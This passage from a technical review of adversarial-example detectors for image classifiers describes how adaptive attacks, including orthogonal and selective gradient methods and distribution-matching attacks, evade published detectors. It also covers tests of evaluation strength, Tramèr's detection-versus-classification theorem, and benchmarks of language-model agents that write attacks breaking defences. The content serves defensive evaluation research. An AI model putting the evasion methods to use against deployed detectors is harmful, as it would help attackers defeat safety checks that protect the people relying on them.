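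The improved attack picks a target class, makes the classifier predict that class by a small margin, and then raises only that class's detector score. It repeats this for each of the nine wrong classes and keeps the best result. At a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Tramèr and colleagues don't say how this figure counts rejected images, but a rejection presumably counts as a success for the defender, because the attack succeeds only if the system accepts the image.

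Yin and colleagues also proposed a version without a separate classifier, in which the detector with the highest score decides the label. Its robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training of a classifier achieves. Doubling the attack steps and using ten restarts lowered the figures by only about one more percentage point, so they are probably close to the true values. This is the only one of the four image detectors that kept a substantial part of its robustness.

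The other two did much worse. Li and colleagues' detector rejects images with unusual class probabilities. An attack aimed only at their classifier got 90% of its CIFAR-10 images past the detector. Changing the attack to match the features of a clean image from another class raised that to 100%.

*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Hu et al., 2019) proposes a detector with two checks. It flags an image if noise changes the classifier's prediction, which catches images close to a class boundary, or if an attack needs many steps to change the label, which catches images far from one. Hu and colleagues' own adaptive attack summed four losses, with an adjustable weight on only one. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this sum by making a high-confidence adversarial example, then searching along the straight line back to the original image for a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced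 both the classifier's accuracy and the detection rate to 0%.

### Two goals in one loss

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) explains why the usual adaptive attack often fails. That attack minimises the sum of a classifier term and λ times a detector term. Suppose λ is 1 and each term is negative when the image fools the corresponding model. An image with a classifier term of 2 and a detector term of −9 has a total of −7, while an image with both terms at −0.5 has a total of −1. Minimising the total therefore favours the first image, which the classifier still labels correctly, even though the second fools both models. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses up its budget on a goal it has already reached.

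A different λ would fix this example, but the right value varies between images and may change during a search. Such waste may also have weakened the adaptive test of Layer Regression.

Bryniarski and colleagues' simpler solution, selective gradient descent, works on one goal at a time. Each step makes the target label more likely if the classifier doesn't yet give it, and otherwise makes detection less likely. If the two goals conflict, though, each step can undo the one before.

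Orthogonal projected gradient descent also works on one goal at a time, but removes the part of each step that would disturb the other goal. Take an image with only two pixels. Suppose (1, 0) is the direction that helps most against the classifier, and (−0.6, 0.8) is the direction that lowers the detector's suspicion most. The directions conflict, because one unit of movement along the first raises the suspicion by 0.6. The method subtracts the part of the first direction that lies along the second:

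(1, 0) − (−0.6) · (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48).

This step is at right angles to the detector's direction, so a small step leaves the suspicion about the same while the attack keeps 64% of its progress against the classifier. Once the label has changed, the attack instead lowers the suspicion, using steps at right angles to the classifier's direction.

Adding the two directions instead gives a sum that depends on their lengths. If the detector's gradient were ten times as long, the sum would be (−5, 8), which would move the image back towards its correct label.

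In a two-pixel image, nothing remains of the step if the directions are exactly opposite. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are far more ways to change it without affecting the detector.

#### Results on four attack detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both methods on four published attack detectors:

- The honeypot defence trains weaknesses into the classifier on purpose, so that attacks exploit them and leave a recognisable pattern of internal activity.
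- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise attacks from the classifier's internal activity.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier that sees a transformed version of the image.
- The steganalysis detector borrows statistics about neighbouring pixels from the search for messages hidden in pictures.

They tested the last detector on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10. They measured the share of attacks that made the classifier output a randomly chosen target label without being detected. The table gives this share for the better of the two new attacks, at a 5% false positive rate except in the last column.

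| Attack detector | Original evaluation | New, budget 0.01 | New, budget 8/255 | New, budget 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The fair comparison with the original evaluations is at a budget of 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The 8/255 column allows about three times as much change. The figures are attack success rates, which set an upper limit on detection rates. The four detectors caught at most 17% of the attacks at 0.01 and none at 8/255. Even a defender willing to reject half of all clean images would have stopped only a minority of attacks.

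The orthogonal method wasn't always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis at a budget of 0.01, it succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 83% for the selective method, so a tester should run both.

The steganalysis result is weaker evidence than the other three. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector using the simpler of its two sets of statistics and replaced its decision rule with a small neural network. Their result shows that an attacker can evade those statistics, but the published version with the richer set might have held up somewhat better. They sent their adversarial images for two of the other detectors, honeypots and Dense Layer Analysis, to the designers, who confirmed that the attacks worked.

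### Planting an adversarial example to test the attack

In each of these cases, nobody knew the original test was too weak until experts devised a better attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a check that needs only the original attack. The check alters the classifier so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist, then tests whether the attack finds one. For most of the defences in the study, the procedure for each test image was as follows.

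1. Make 999 randomly altered copies of the image inside the perturbation budget, and one copy at the very edge of it, with every pixel value changed by the full ε.
2. Run the image and all the copies through the classifier up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. It must put the original and the 999 inner copies in one class and the edge copy in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
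4. Run the original attack on this new classifier with the same budget. The edge copy is an adversarial example by construction, so a good attack should find it or another one.
5. Try a similar number of random changes. If they succeed about as often as the attack, the task was too easy to be informative, or the attack is poor.

The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 images from CIFAR-10 and required a score of at least 0.95.

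Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. One of the eleven was the evaluation of a classifier by Sarkar and colleagues (2021) that nobody had yet broken. The original attack found an adversarial example in the test only 4% of the time, because a bug let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack when they should have stayed fixed. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and increased the number of attack steps, the attack succeeded in the test 100% of the time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less.

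#### The version for attack detectors

When a defense includes an attack detector, the planted example must also pass the detector, so the tester redraws the edge copy until one passes. For attacks that imitate a clean image from another class, the tester also supplies a few images of the second class that lie outside the budget and pass the detector.

This isn't enough, because the detector may accept nearly every image in the artificial task, and an attack that ignored the detector would then pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, which uses an edge copy that the detector flags and requires the attack to find an image that changes the label and is also flagged. A good attack should pass both tests, since it can move the detector's score in either direction.

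An attack that ignores the detector can't pass both versions of the test. Suppose it always changes the label, and the detector flags 30% of its images in each version. It then scores 0.7 on the regular test and 0.3 on the inverted one. The two scores add up to 1 whatever share the detector flags, so the lower one can't exceed 0.5.

ML-LOO, a detector by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), fits this pattern. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63. Zimmermann and colleagues then wrote an attack that fooled the classifier while matching the features of a clean image. It scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12% at a 5% false positive rate.

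The other two attack detectors among the thirteen were the honeypot defence and the noise test by Roth and colleagues. The original evaluations of both also failed. Bryniarski and colleagues' attack broke the honeypot defence but also fell short of 0.95, so a stronger attack may exist.

#### How far to trust the test

All thirteen defences turned out to be breakable, so the figure of eleven is like a detection rate without a false positive rate. The closest substitute is the result for the thirteen improved attacks that broke the defences, four of which also failed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that these four were weaker than they could have been, which is plausible, but the four still broke their defences, so an attack that fails the test can still be useful.

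Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move images away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of away from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't reveal this bug because its two-class classifier never makes a mistake on the clean image. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the task was too easy.

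Passing the test is therefore a minimum requirement, but a useful one, because reviewers can ask for it without breaking the defence themselves. The test would suit Layer Regression, whose score doesn't depend on the classifier's last layer.

### How much the attacker needs to know

Designers of attack detectors often reply that real attackers don't have full access to the system, and that a detector is worth having if it makes attacks harder to carry out. Granese and colleagues used the argument about limited access to defend their pool of detectors.

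Adaptive attacks need little extra computing time. Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet with a single graphics processor. Designing an attack is a greater burden because it takes expert time, but only the first attacker has to do that work if the code becomes public, as it did for both the 2020 and the 2021 studies.

The argument about access depends on what the attacker lacks. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, built one attack for many detectors. It needs white-box access to the classifier, but the attacker doesn't have to tailor it to a particular detector. Many detectors assume that adversarial images produce unusual activity inside the network, so the attack makes that activity look normal in every layer at once. It alters 250 images together and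 minimises

γ · (sum over layers of the discrepancy from clean images) + classification loss for the target labels.

The discrepancy is the maximum mean discrepancy that Grosse and colleagues used to detect attacks, and γ sets its weight.

Kaya and colleagues first matched only the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which is the layer that SAMMD, a recent detector, uses to judge whole sets of images. SAMMD had detected every set of 30 PGD examples, but it detected only 1% of sets of 100 images from this attack. Similar tests on most earlier layers still detected between 80% and 100% of the sets. Matching all the layers reduced detection to between 0% and 3% at every layer, with a false positive rate of 5%.

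The choice of γ shows the same conflict between two goals as in Bryniarski and colleagues' work:

| γ | Attacks that reach the target label | Sets of 300 images that SAMMD detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

A simple weighted sum worked here because Kaya and colleagues searched for a good weight. Without further changes, the attack defeated five published detectors, some for single images and some for sets. The designers of three had tested them adaptively and considered them secure. Keeping a detector secret therefore gives little protection if the attacker has the classifier and the detector relies on the same assumption as the others.

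Keeping the classifier secret helps more. The attacker then has to develop the attack on a substitute classifier and hope that it also works on the real one. Kaya and colleagues call their attack only moderately successful in that setting, and Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time. Carlini and Wagner had much more success in 2017, but they transferred their attack between two very similar copies of a network.

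The designers' reply is therefore reasonable for a system whose classifier is private, but not for one built on a freely downloadable classifier. The reply also doesn't justify reporting only static attacks, because the benefit of secrecy depends on how similar a classifier the attacker can obtain, which a static test doesn't measure.

### Training detectors against their attackers

A designer can also accept the attacker with full knowledge and train the detector for that case. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, call their version RADAR. It leaves the classifier alone and alternates between an attacker, who looks for images that fool both the classifier and the detector, and the detector, which learns to flag those images. In outline, the objective is

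minimise over the detector's weights the average of: the largest value, over changes within the budget, of (classifier's loss + detector's loss).

Summing two losses causes the problems described above, so Lapid and colleagues generate the training attacks with the selective and orthogonal methods from Bryniarski and colleagues. They report much better detection of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet with six detector designs.

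They also stress that the method avoids the loss of accuracy that adversarial training usually causes in a classifier. It does, because the classifier doesn't change. But a detector that learns to flag carefully disguised attacks may also flag more clean images, so the false positive rate is the figure to check.

Researchers had trained detectors on attacks against them before Lapid and colleagues, who call their approach a new paradigm and describe how to make detectors robust as an open question. Metzen and colleagues trained a detector against attacks on both the classifier and the detector in 2017, and Yin and colleagues trained their per-class detectors on attacks against those detectors. The earlier results support this kind of training. Yin and colleagues' system kept more of its robustness than the other image detectors in the 2020 study, and Granese and colleagues recovered part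 of their combination's lost performance by retraining it on adaptive examples.

Kaya and colleagues found something similar for their own attack, which detectors handled acceptably only after training on more than 1,000 examples of it. In all these cases, the training covers only the attacks the designer thought of. Yin and colleagues' detectors still performed worse against an attack with a better objective, and the orthogonal and selective methods are not unseen attacks for a detector trained on them.

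### Automating adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand, and that no automated tool could ever evaluate defences comprehensively. The limits of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's automated tool, supported this view at the time. The two groups tested four of the same defences, and AutoAttack only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to attack detectors.

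AI agents have since weakened that conclusion, because an agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents built on language models can do this. The preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describes 75 implementations of image defences, some of which detect attacks. Of these, 51 are research code and 24 are simplified versions from a course on breaking defences. An agent breaks a defence if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

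| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The scores are from the first half of 2025, and later models probably do better. The scores cover defences of every kind, with no separate rate for attack detectors. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have also devised white-box algorithms for attacking language models, and that these outperformed more than 30 existing human-designed methods.

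## Published detection claims checked against a theorem

Re-testing an attack detector usually requires someone who can write a good attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proposes a check that needs only the published figures. It proves that anyone with a detector robust up to a distance ε could build a classifier robust up to ε/2, though the classifier might be impractically slow. Researchers have tested robust classifiers more carefully than detectors, so a reader can compare a new detection claim with the best classifier known at half the distance. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier better than any known at the time.

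### Risk with and without the option to reject

The theorem treats a classifier and its attack detector as one system f, which either labels an input or rejects it (written ⊥). The system's risk is its error rate on clean inputs, counting rejections as errors.

For a classifier that can't reject, the robust risk at distance ε is the share of clean inputs x, with correct label y, for which

f(x̂) ≠ y for at least one x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

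Here d is any metric, such as the L∞ or L2 distance. For a system that can reject, the robust risk with detection is the share of clean inputs for which

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ for at least one x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

Without the condition on the clean input, a system could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Both definitions cover every change within ε. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk.

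### The theorem and its proof

Suppose f has risk α, and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. Then, by the theorem, one can build a classifier g with risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. Given an input x̂, g works as follows.

1. Run f on x̂. If f gives a label, return it.
2. If f rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts. Call it x′ and return its label, f(x′).
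3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

On clean inputs, g does at least as well as f because it copies every label that f gives. To prove that g is robust, suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂ and g returns a wrong label. There are three ways this could happen:

- f accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label. Then f is not robust on x, because x̂ is within ε of x.
- The search found an x′ with the wrong label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so again f accepts and mislabels an input within ε of x.
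- f rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂. That includes the clean input x, and rejecting a clean input is an error.

So whenever g fails on an input, f fails on it too, and g's robust risk can't exceed β.

The half can be explained with a single pixel whose clean value is 100, with ε set to 8. If the attacker moves the pixel to 104, g searches from 100 to 108. This range includes the clean value, so f will accept at least one value in it. Nothing in the range is more than 8 away from the clean value, so f correctly labels any value it accepts. If the attacker moved the pixel to 105, a search radius of 4 would miss the clean value, while a radius of 5 would reach 110, where f's robustness no longer holds. The search radius must be at least the attacker's distance, and the two together can't exceed ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message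 can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 may need unlimited computation. Within 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ candidate images. A gradient search might quickly find an accepted one, but this isn't guaranteed with a deep network.

Tramèr also proves the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a system that detects attacks up to ε by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. This search is just as slow. The system also rejects clean inputs near a class boundary, so its accuracy on clean inputs falls to the original classifier's robust accuracy.

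### A claim at 8/255

Suppose a paper claims 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a system that can reject inputs. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. In 2022, the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255, so the claim implies an advance of about 11 percentage points on a much-studied problem.

Letting a classifier reject inputs could still raise robust accuracy by about 15 points, if running time doesn't matter. Classifiers of the same kind scored about 64% at 8/255 without rejection, and the reverse construction would turn 79% at 4/255 into 79% at 8/255 with rejection.

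### Fourteen published attack detectors

Few papers on attack detectors report robust risk with detection, so Tramèr estimated it from other figures:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false positive rate − miss rate − classifier's error rate on clean inputs.

The bound is conservative because an input counts twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector wrongly flags it. The check can't be applied directly to the main results for Layer Regression, because they are reported as AUROCs, and an AUROC alone gives no useful bound.

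The 16 claims cover 14 attack detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Nine of the claims, including those by Miller and colleagues (2019) and Raghuram and colleagues (2021), compare as follows.

| Attack detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST, L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
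| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 claims beat the best classifier by 2 to 74 percentage points. Tramèr describes all twelve as implying robustness far beyond the state of the art, which overstates the smallest gaps. For example, Hu and colleagues' claim on ImageNet is 7%, against 5% for the best classifier.

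The check is most useful for the claims by Raghuram and colleagues, who used an adaptive attack. Their MNIST budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often submit a genuine picture of another digit, which no attack detector should flag. The published figures are enough to infer that their adaptive attack missed this option.

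Later attacks defeated or badly weakened at least seven of the twelve, including three in the 2017 study by Carlini and Wagner and another three in the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues. All these attacks came before the 2022 paper, so they show that the check fits known failures but not that it can predict new ones.

The check also missed a failure. The noise test by Roth and colleagues is one of the two attack detectors that stayed below the yardstick, but the 2020 attack cut its detection rate to 0%.

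### The best robust classifiers now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by robust accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255. The top classifier, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which surveys all 98 robust models in the ranking, names MeanSparse, a modified version of that classifier, as the most robust, at 75.28%. But a stronger attack, also recorded on RobustBench, cuts this to 73.10%.

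*DIGN* (2026) reports 76.11% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for a defence that uses noise. AutoAttack alone is a weak test of such defences, and MeanSparse's drop in accuracy is a reason to wait for results under stronger attacks before using this figure as a benchmark.

The leaderboard has no results at 4/255. For the 2021 classifiers behind the 79%, accuracy at 4/255 was about 60% of the way from accuracy at 8/255 to clean accuracy. If the same holds for the current leader, which has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, it would score about 86% at 4/255. The hypothetical claim of 90% would then be 4 points above the leader's estimated score, compared with 11 points above the 79%.

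The published detection claims for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 that implied a more robust classifier than any known in 2022 still imply one more robust than any on the leaderboard. Lee and colleagues' claim implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and Li and colleagues' claim implies one with 80% at 13/255. No classifier on the leaderboard reaches 74% even at 8/255. Ma and Liu's claim implies 96% at 4/255, which is higher than the clean accuracy of every classifier listed.

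Further progress looks slow. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, and they predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%. People also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. The researchers estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. By the theorem, a detection claim well above 90% at 16/255 would imply that a classifier can beat people at 8/255.

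*A Few Large Shifts* reports 83.08% robust accuracy under an adaptive attack for a detector paired with an adversarially trained classifier, which reaches 55.88% alone. An attacked image counts as a success in this figure if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it. Tramèr's definition also counts rejected clean images as failures, so the false positive rate has to be subtracted before the figure is checked against the theorem.

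### Whether beating the yardstick refutes a claim

A detection claim that implies a breakthrough could still be true. The theorem refutes the claim only if no classifier, however slow, could reach the implied accuracy. Otherwise, a designer can reply that g is far too slow to compare with real classifiers, and that detection may be easier than classification for programs that have to run in a reasonable time.

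Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether extra computation could make classifiers more robust, but gives reasons to doubt it. Building the classifier g takes no more training data than the detector f, and lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarially trained classifiers reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but make errors on new ones. Also, g uses its extra computation only after training, which should help less than unlimited computation during training.

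The argument about data is weaker for attack detectors that use large models, such as CLIP, trained on outside data. The 79% comes from a classifier trained without such data, so a detector that beats it may do so because of that data. The results of Bartoldson and colleagues don't settle the question, because they increased both synthetic data and computation during training.

Certified defences, whose robustness is proved mathematically rather than tested, offer some evidence for Tramèr's view. On CIFAR-10, one certified system that can reject inputs has a robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier has 39% at 4/255. At 16/255 and 8/255 respectively, the figures are 32% and 33%. These figures are close to what the theorem implies, but they come from only one system and one classifier.

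Later theoretical results are mixed. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved that when attacker and defender have limited computing power, a classification task can be defended by detection exactly when it can be defended by correcting the output. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also proved that correction works but detection is impossible for a particular generative task. The October 2026 revision, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), proves that a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. Tramèr had left this possibility open, but the proof concerns generative tasks and has little bearing on image classifiers.

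A sceptic can also turn the construction into an attack. The sceptic starts with a rejected image within ε/2 of a clean one, then uses a gradient search to look for an accepted image within ε/2 of the rejected one. If the system mislabels the accepted image, that image is a successful adaptive attack within ε of the clean one.

### Static attacks, patches and sound

The theorem applies only to a system that is robust to every change within ε. A 95% detection rate on PGD examples doesn't cover the other inputs that the search might find, so it doesn't imply a robust classifier. Most of the 14 papers tested only static attacks, and Tramèr read their results as estimates of the worst case. If such a result beats the yardstick, the measured rate may still be accurate, but it probably won't hold against an adaptive attack. Likewise, the theorem gives no reason to doubt Layer Regression's 0.98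 against static attacks.

The theorem doesn't cover printed patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, is not a metric. Suppose one small patch changes the top left corner of an image and another changes the bottom right. A single patch that made both changes would have to cover most of the image, so its size would exceed the combined size of the two small patches. This violates the triangle inequality, which the proof relies on.

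The proof would work for audio files, with transcripts as labels, if the claim limits the change in a metric such as L∞ and covers every wrong transcript, not only planted phrases. Playing the file in a room adds echo and background noise, which can easily change the waveform by more than ε. When it does, a claim about files within ε doesn't apply to the recording.

### Attack detectors built from robust classifiers

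Palumbo, Guo and colleagues used the reverse construction to build a working defence in *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023). They replaced the exhaustive search with PGD and rejected any input whose label PGD could change within a small radius. They also retrained the classifier on the unlabelled test inputs, including attacked ones. The defence reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under their own adaptive attack.

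It is less clear how much of this came from rejection. Without the retraining, rejection raised an adversarially trained classifier's score from 44.8% to 63.4% in the main comparison, but a similar system scored only 45.8% in the paper's comparison of attack losses. The 79% was the best result measured by 2022, but Palumbo and colleagues cite it as a theoretical upper bound and take staying below it as evidence that their evaluation is reliable. The noise test by Roth and colleagues also stayed below it.

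In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that such studies usually don't penalize a system for rejecting an altered input, even if the change is tiny and the classifier would have labelled the input correctly. They propose a penalty for rejection that is largest for the smallest changes, so a system that rejects too readily no longer looks robust.

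Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, say Tramèr's construction takes too much computation to deploy and replace its search with a calculation. Their method uses the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the top two classes, and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the classifier's outputs can change as the input moves. An input that a small perturbation has just pushed across a class boundary can't have a large margin, so the system rejects every input whose margin is too small.

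With a valid constant for the whole network, this method provably catches every successful attack within the L2 budget. Useful constants aren't available for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors rejected every attack tested within the budget, and the proof covered 62% to 82% of them.

In catching attacks, the detectors also reject clean images. At an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one of them rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarially training the classifier cut this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

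## Recent attack detectors that report adaptive tests

Mumcu and Yilmaz tried only one weighting in their adaptive test of Layer Regression, so it is unclear how much a better attack would lower its score. *A Few Large Shifts*, which Sanggeon Yun and four colleagues posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, reports on adaptive attacks against a similar detector in much more detail. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, the detector catches 99.3% of static PGD attacks. When PGD also targets the detector, 77% to 79% of attacks succeed at the same budget and false positive rate.

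### Growth between layers

Like Layer Regression, the detector looks for a disturbance that grows inside the classifier. Yun and colleagues assume that it grows abnormally at a few steps between layers instead of evenly throughout. If zₖ(x) is the output of layer k and Dₖ is the number of values in it, the change at that layer is

dₖ = ‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ,

and the growth to the next layer is Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / dₖ. In an invented example, the changes at five successive layers are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.60 and 0.90. The growth factors are 2, 1.5, 20 and 1.5, so one step accounts for 80% of their total.

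Growth at a step counts as abnormal if it exceeds the mean by more than three standard deviations, both measured for that step under harmless changes (random crops, mirror images and random noise). Yun and colleagues measured this on four classifiers and three datasets. At least one step showed abnormal growth for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. Under attack, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the total on average.

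The 70% figure is weaker evidence, because there is no matching figure for harmless changes, and some steps may strongly amplify any change. On CIFAR-10, the largest growth was usually at the last step, where the classifier computes its logits, partly because the attacks are designed to change the logits. For two of the four classifiers on ImageNet, the largest growth was usually at the first step after the pixels.

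### Two scores from one image

A deployed detector can't calculate these growth factors because it doesn't have the clean original, so Yun and colleagues use two scores computed from the input image alone.

Recovery Testing (RT) works in the opposite direction to Layer Regression. Small networks, trained on clean images, try to rebuild the outputs of earlier layers from the last layer before the logits. If n is the number of rebuilt layers and eₖ the squared error at layer k, the score is

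RT = (log n − H) · log(average eₖ),

where H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax, which turns them into shares adding up to 1. The first factor is zero if all the errors are equal and largest if one layer has nearly all the error. For example, errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 0, while errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, which have the same average, give about 0.78.

Logit-layer Testing (LT) covers the last step, which RT can't check because no later layer exists to rebuild the logits from. It applies a few learned transformations to the image and compares the effect on the output with the effect on the inner layers. Leaving out small constants, the score is

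LT = average over the transformations of log(entropy of the prediction × change in output / change in inner layers).

Each transformation initially leaves the image unchanged. Training on clean images then lowers LT itself, which favours transformations that disturb the inner layers without changing the prediction. An adversarial image should score high because its prediction is less stable.

LT depends heavily on the classifier's confidence. Without the entropy term, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.986 to 0.594 for PGD and from 0.996 to 0.571 for AutoAttack. Confidence is also easy for an attacker to control, because it is computed directly from the logits.

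The detector combines the two scores by ranking each against the scores of clean images, converting each rank to a position on the standard normal curve, and adding the squares of the two positions. An image that scores higher than 99% of clean images on both gets 2.33² + 2.33², or about 10.8. Squaring means that unusually low scores also raise the total, so an attacker has to aim for typical scores.

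### A threshold from clean images alone

The threshold uses clean images that played no part in fitting the scores. With n such images and a target false positive rate α, it is the k-th smallest of their scores, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

For 5,000 calibration images and a target false-alarm rate α of 5%, the threshold is the 4,751st score in the ranking. If a new clean image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. This bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a single small set can give a rate far from the target. With 100 images, the measured rate averaged 5.25% and had a standard deviation of two percentage points. With 5,000 images, the measured rate was 5.58%.

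This fitting uses no attacks. However, the layers at which RT and LT start seem to have been chosen by comparing AUROCs on the test attacks, as with Layer Regression. The choice matters less here, since starting both scores at the same layer lowers the average AUROC by about 0.01.

### Results against static attacks

The strongest competitor to Yun and colleagues' detector is BEYOND, an attack detector from *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024). BEYOND uses a ready-made self-supervised model, meaning one that learned to represent images without labels, to compare an image with slightly altered copies called neighbours. It flags an image whose representation is unlike those of its neighbours or whose label disagrees with theirs. BEYOND also needs no attacks for training, but its extra model has 11.9 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-10 classifier it protects, compared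 with 1.5 times for the combined RT and LT detector.

| Static attack | RT | LT | Combined | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.9993 | 0.9750 | 0.9985 | 0.9889 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 0.9999 | 0.9960 | 0.9999 | 0.9916 |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 0.8538 | 0.9747 | 0.9595 | 0.9927 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.9431 | 0.9618 | 0.9760 | 0.9759 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 0.9999 | 0.9789 | 0.9999 | 0.9626 |
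| ImageNet, CW | 0.9218 | 0.9406 | 0.9119 | 0.9546 |

The 0.9999 for PGD on ImageNet was measured at a perturbation budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. Against CW on ImageNet, the combination does worse than either of its two parts, and BEYOND does better than all three. Yun and colleagues give no AUROC for AutoAttack on ImageNet.

The AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10 conflicts with another in the same paper. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the combined detector catches 88.9% of AutoAttack examples at a 5% false positive rate and only 93.9% at a 50% rate. These detection rates and the ones reported between them limit the AUROC to about 0.96, but the table gives 0.9999 for the same classifier and budget, so the two results can't come from the same set of scores. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 88.9% detection rate is the more useful figure for a defender.

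### Results against adaptive attacks

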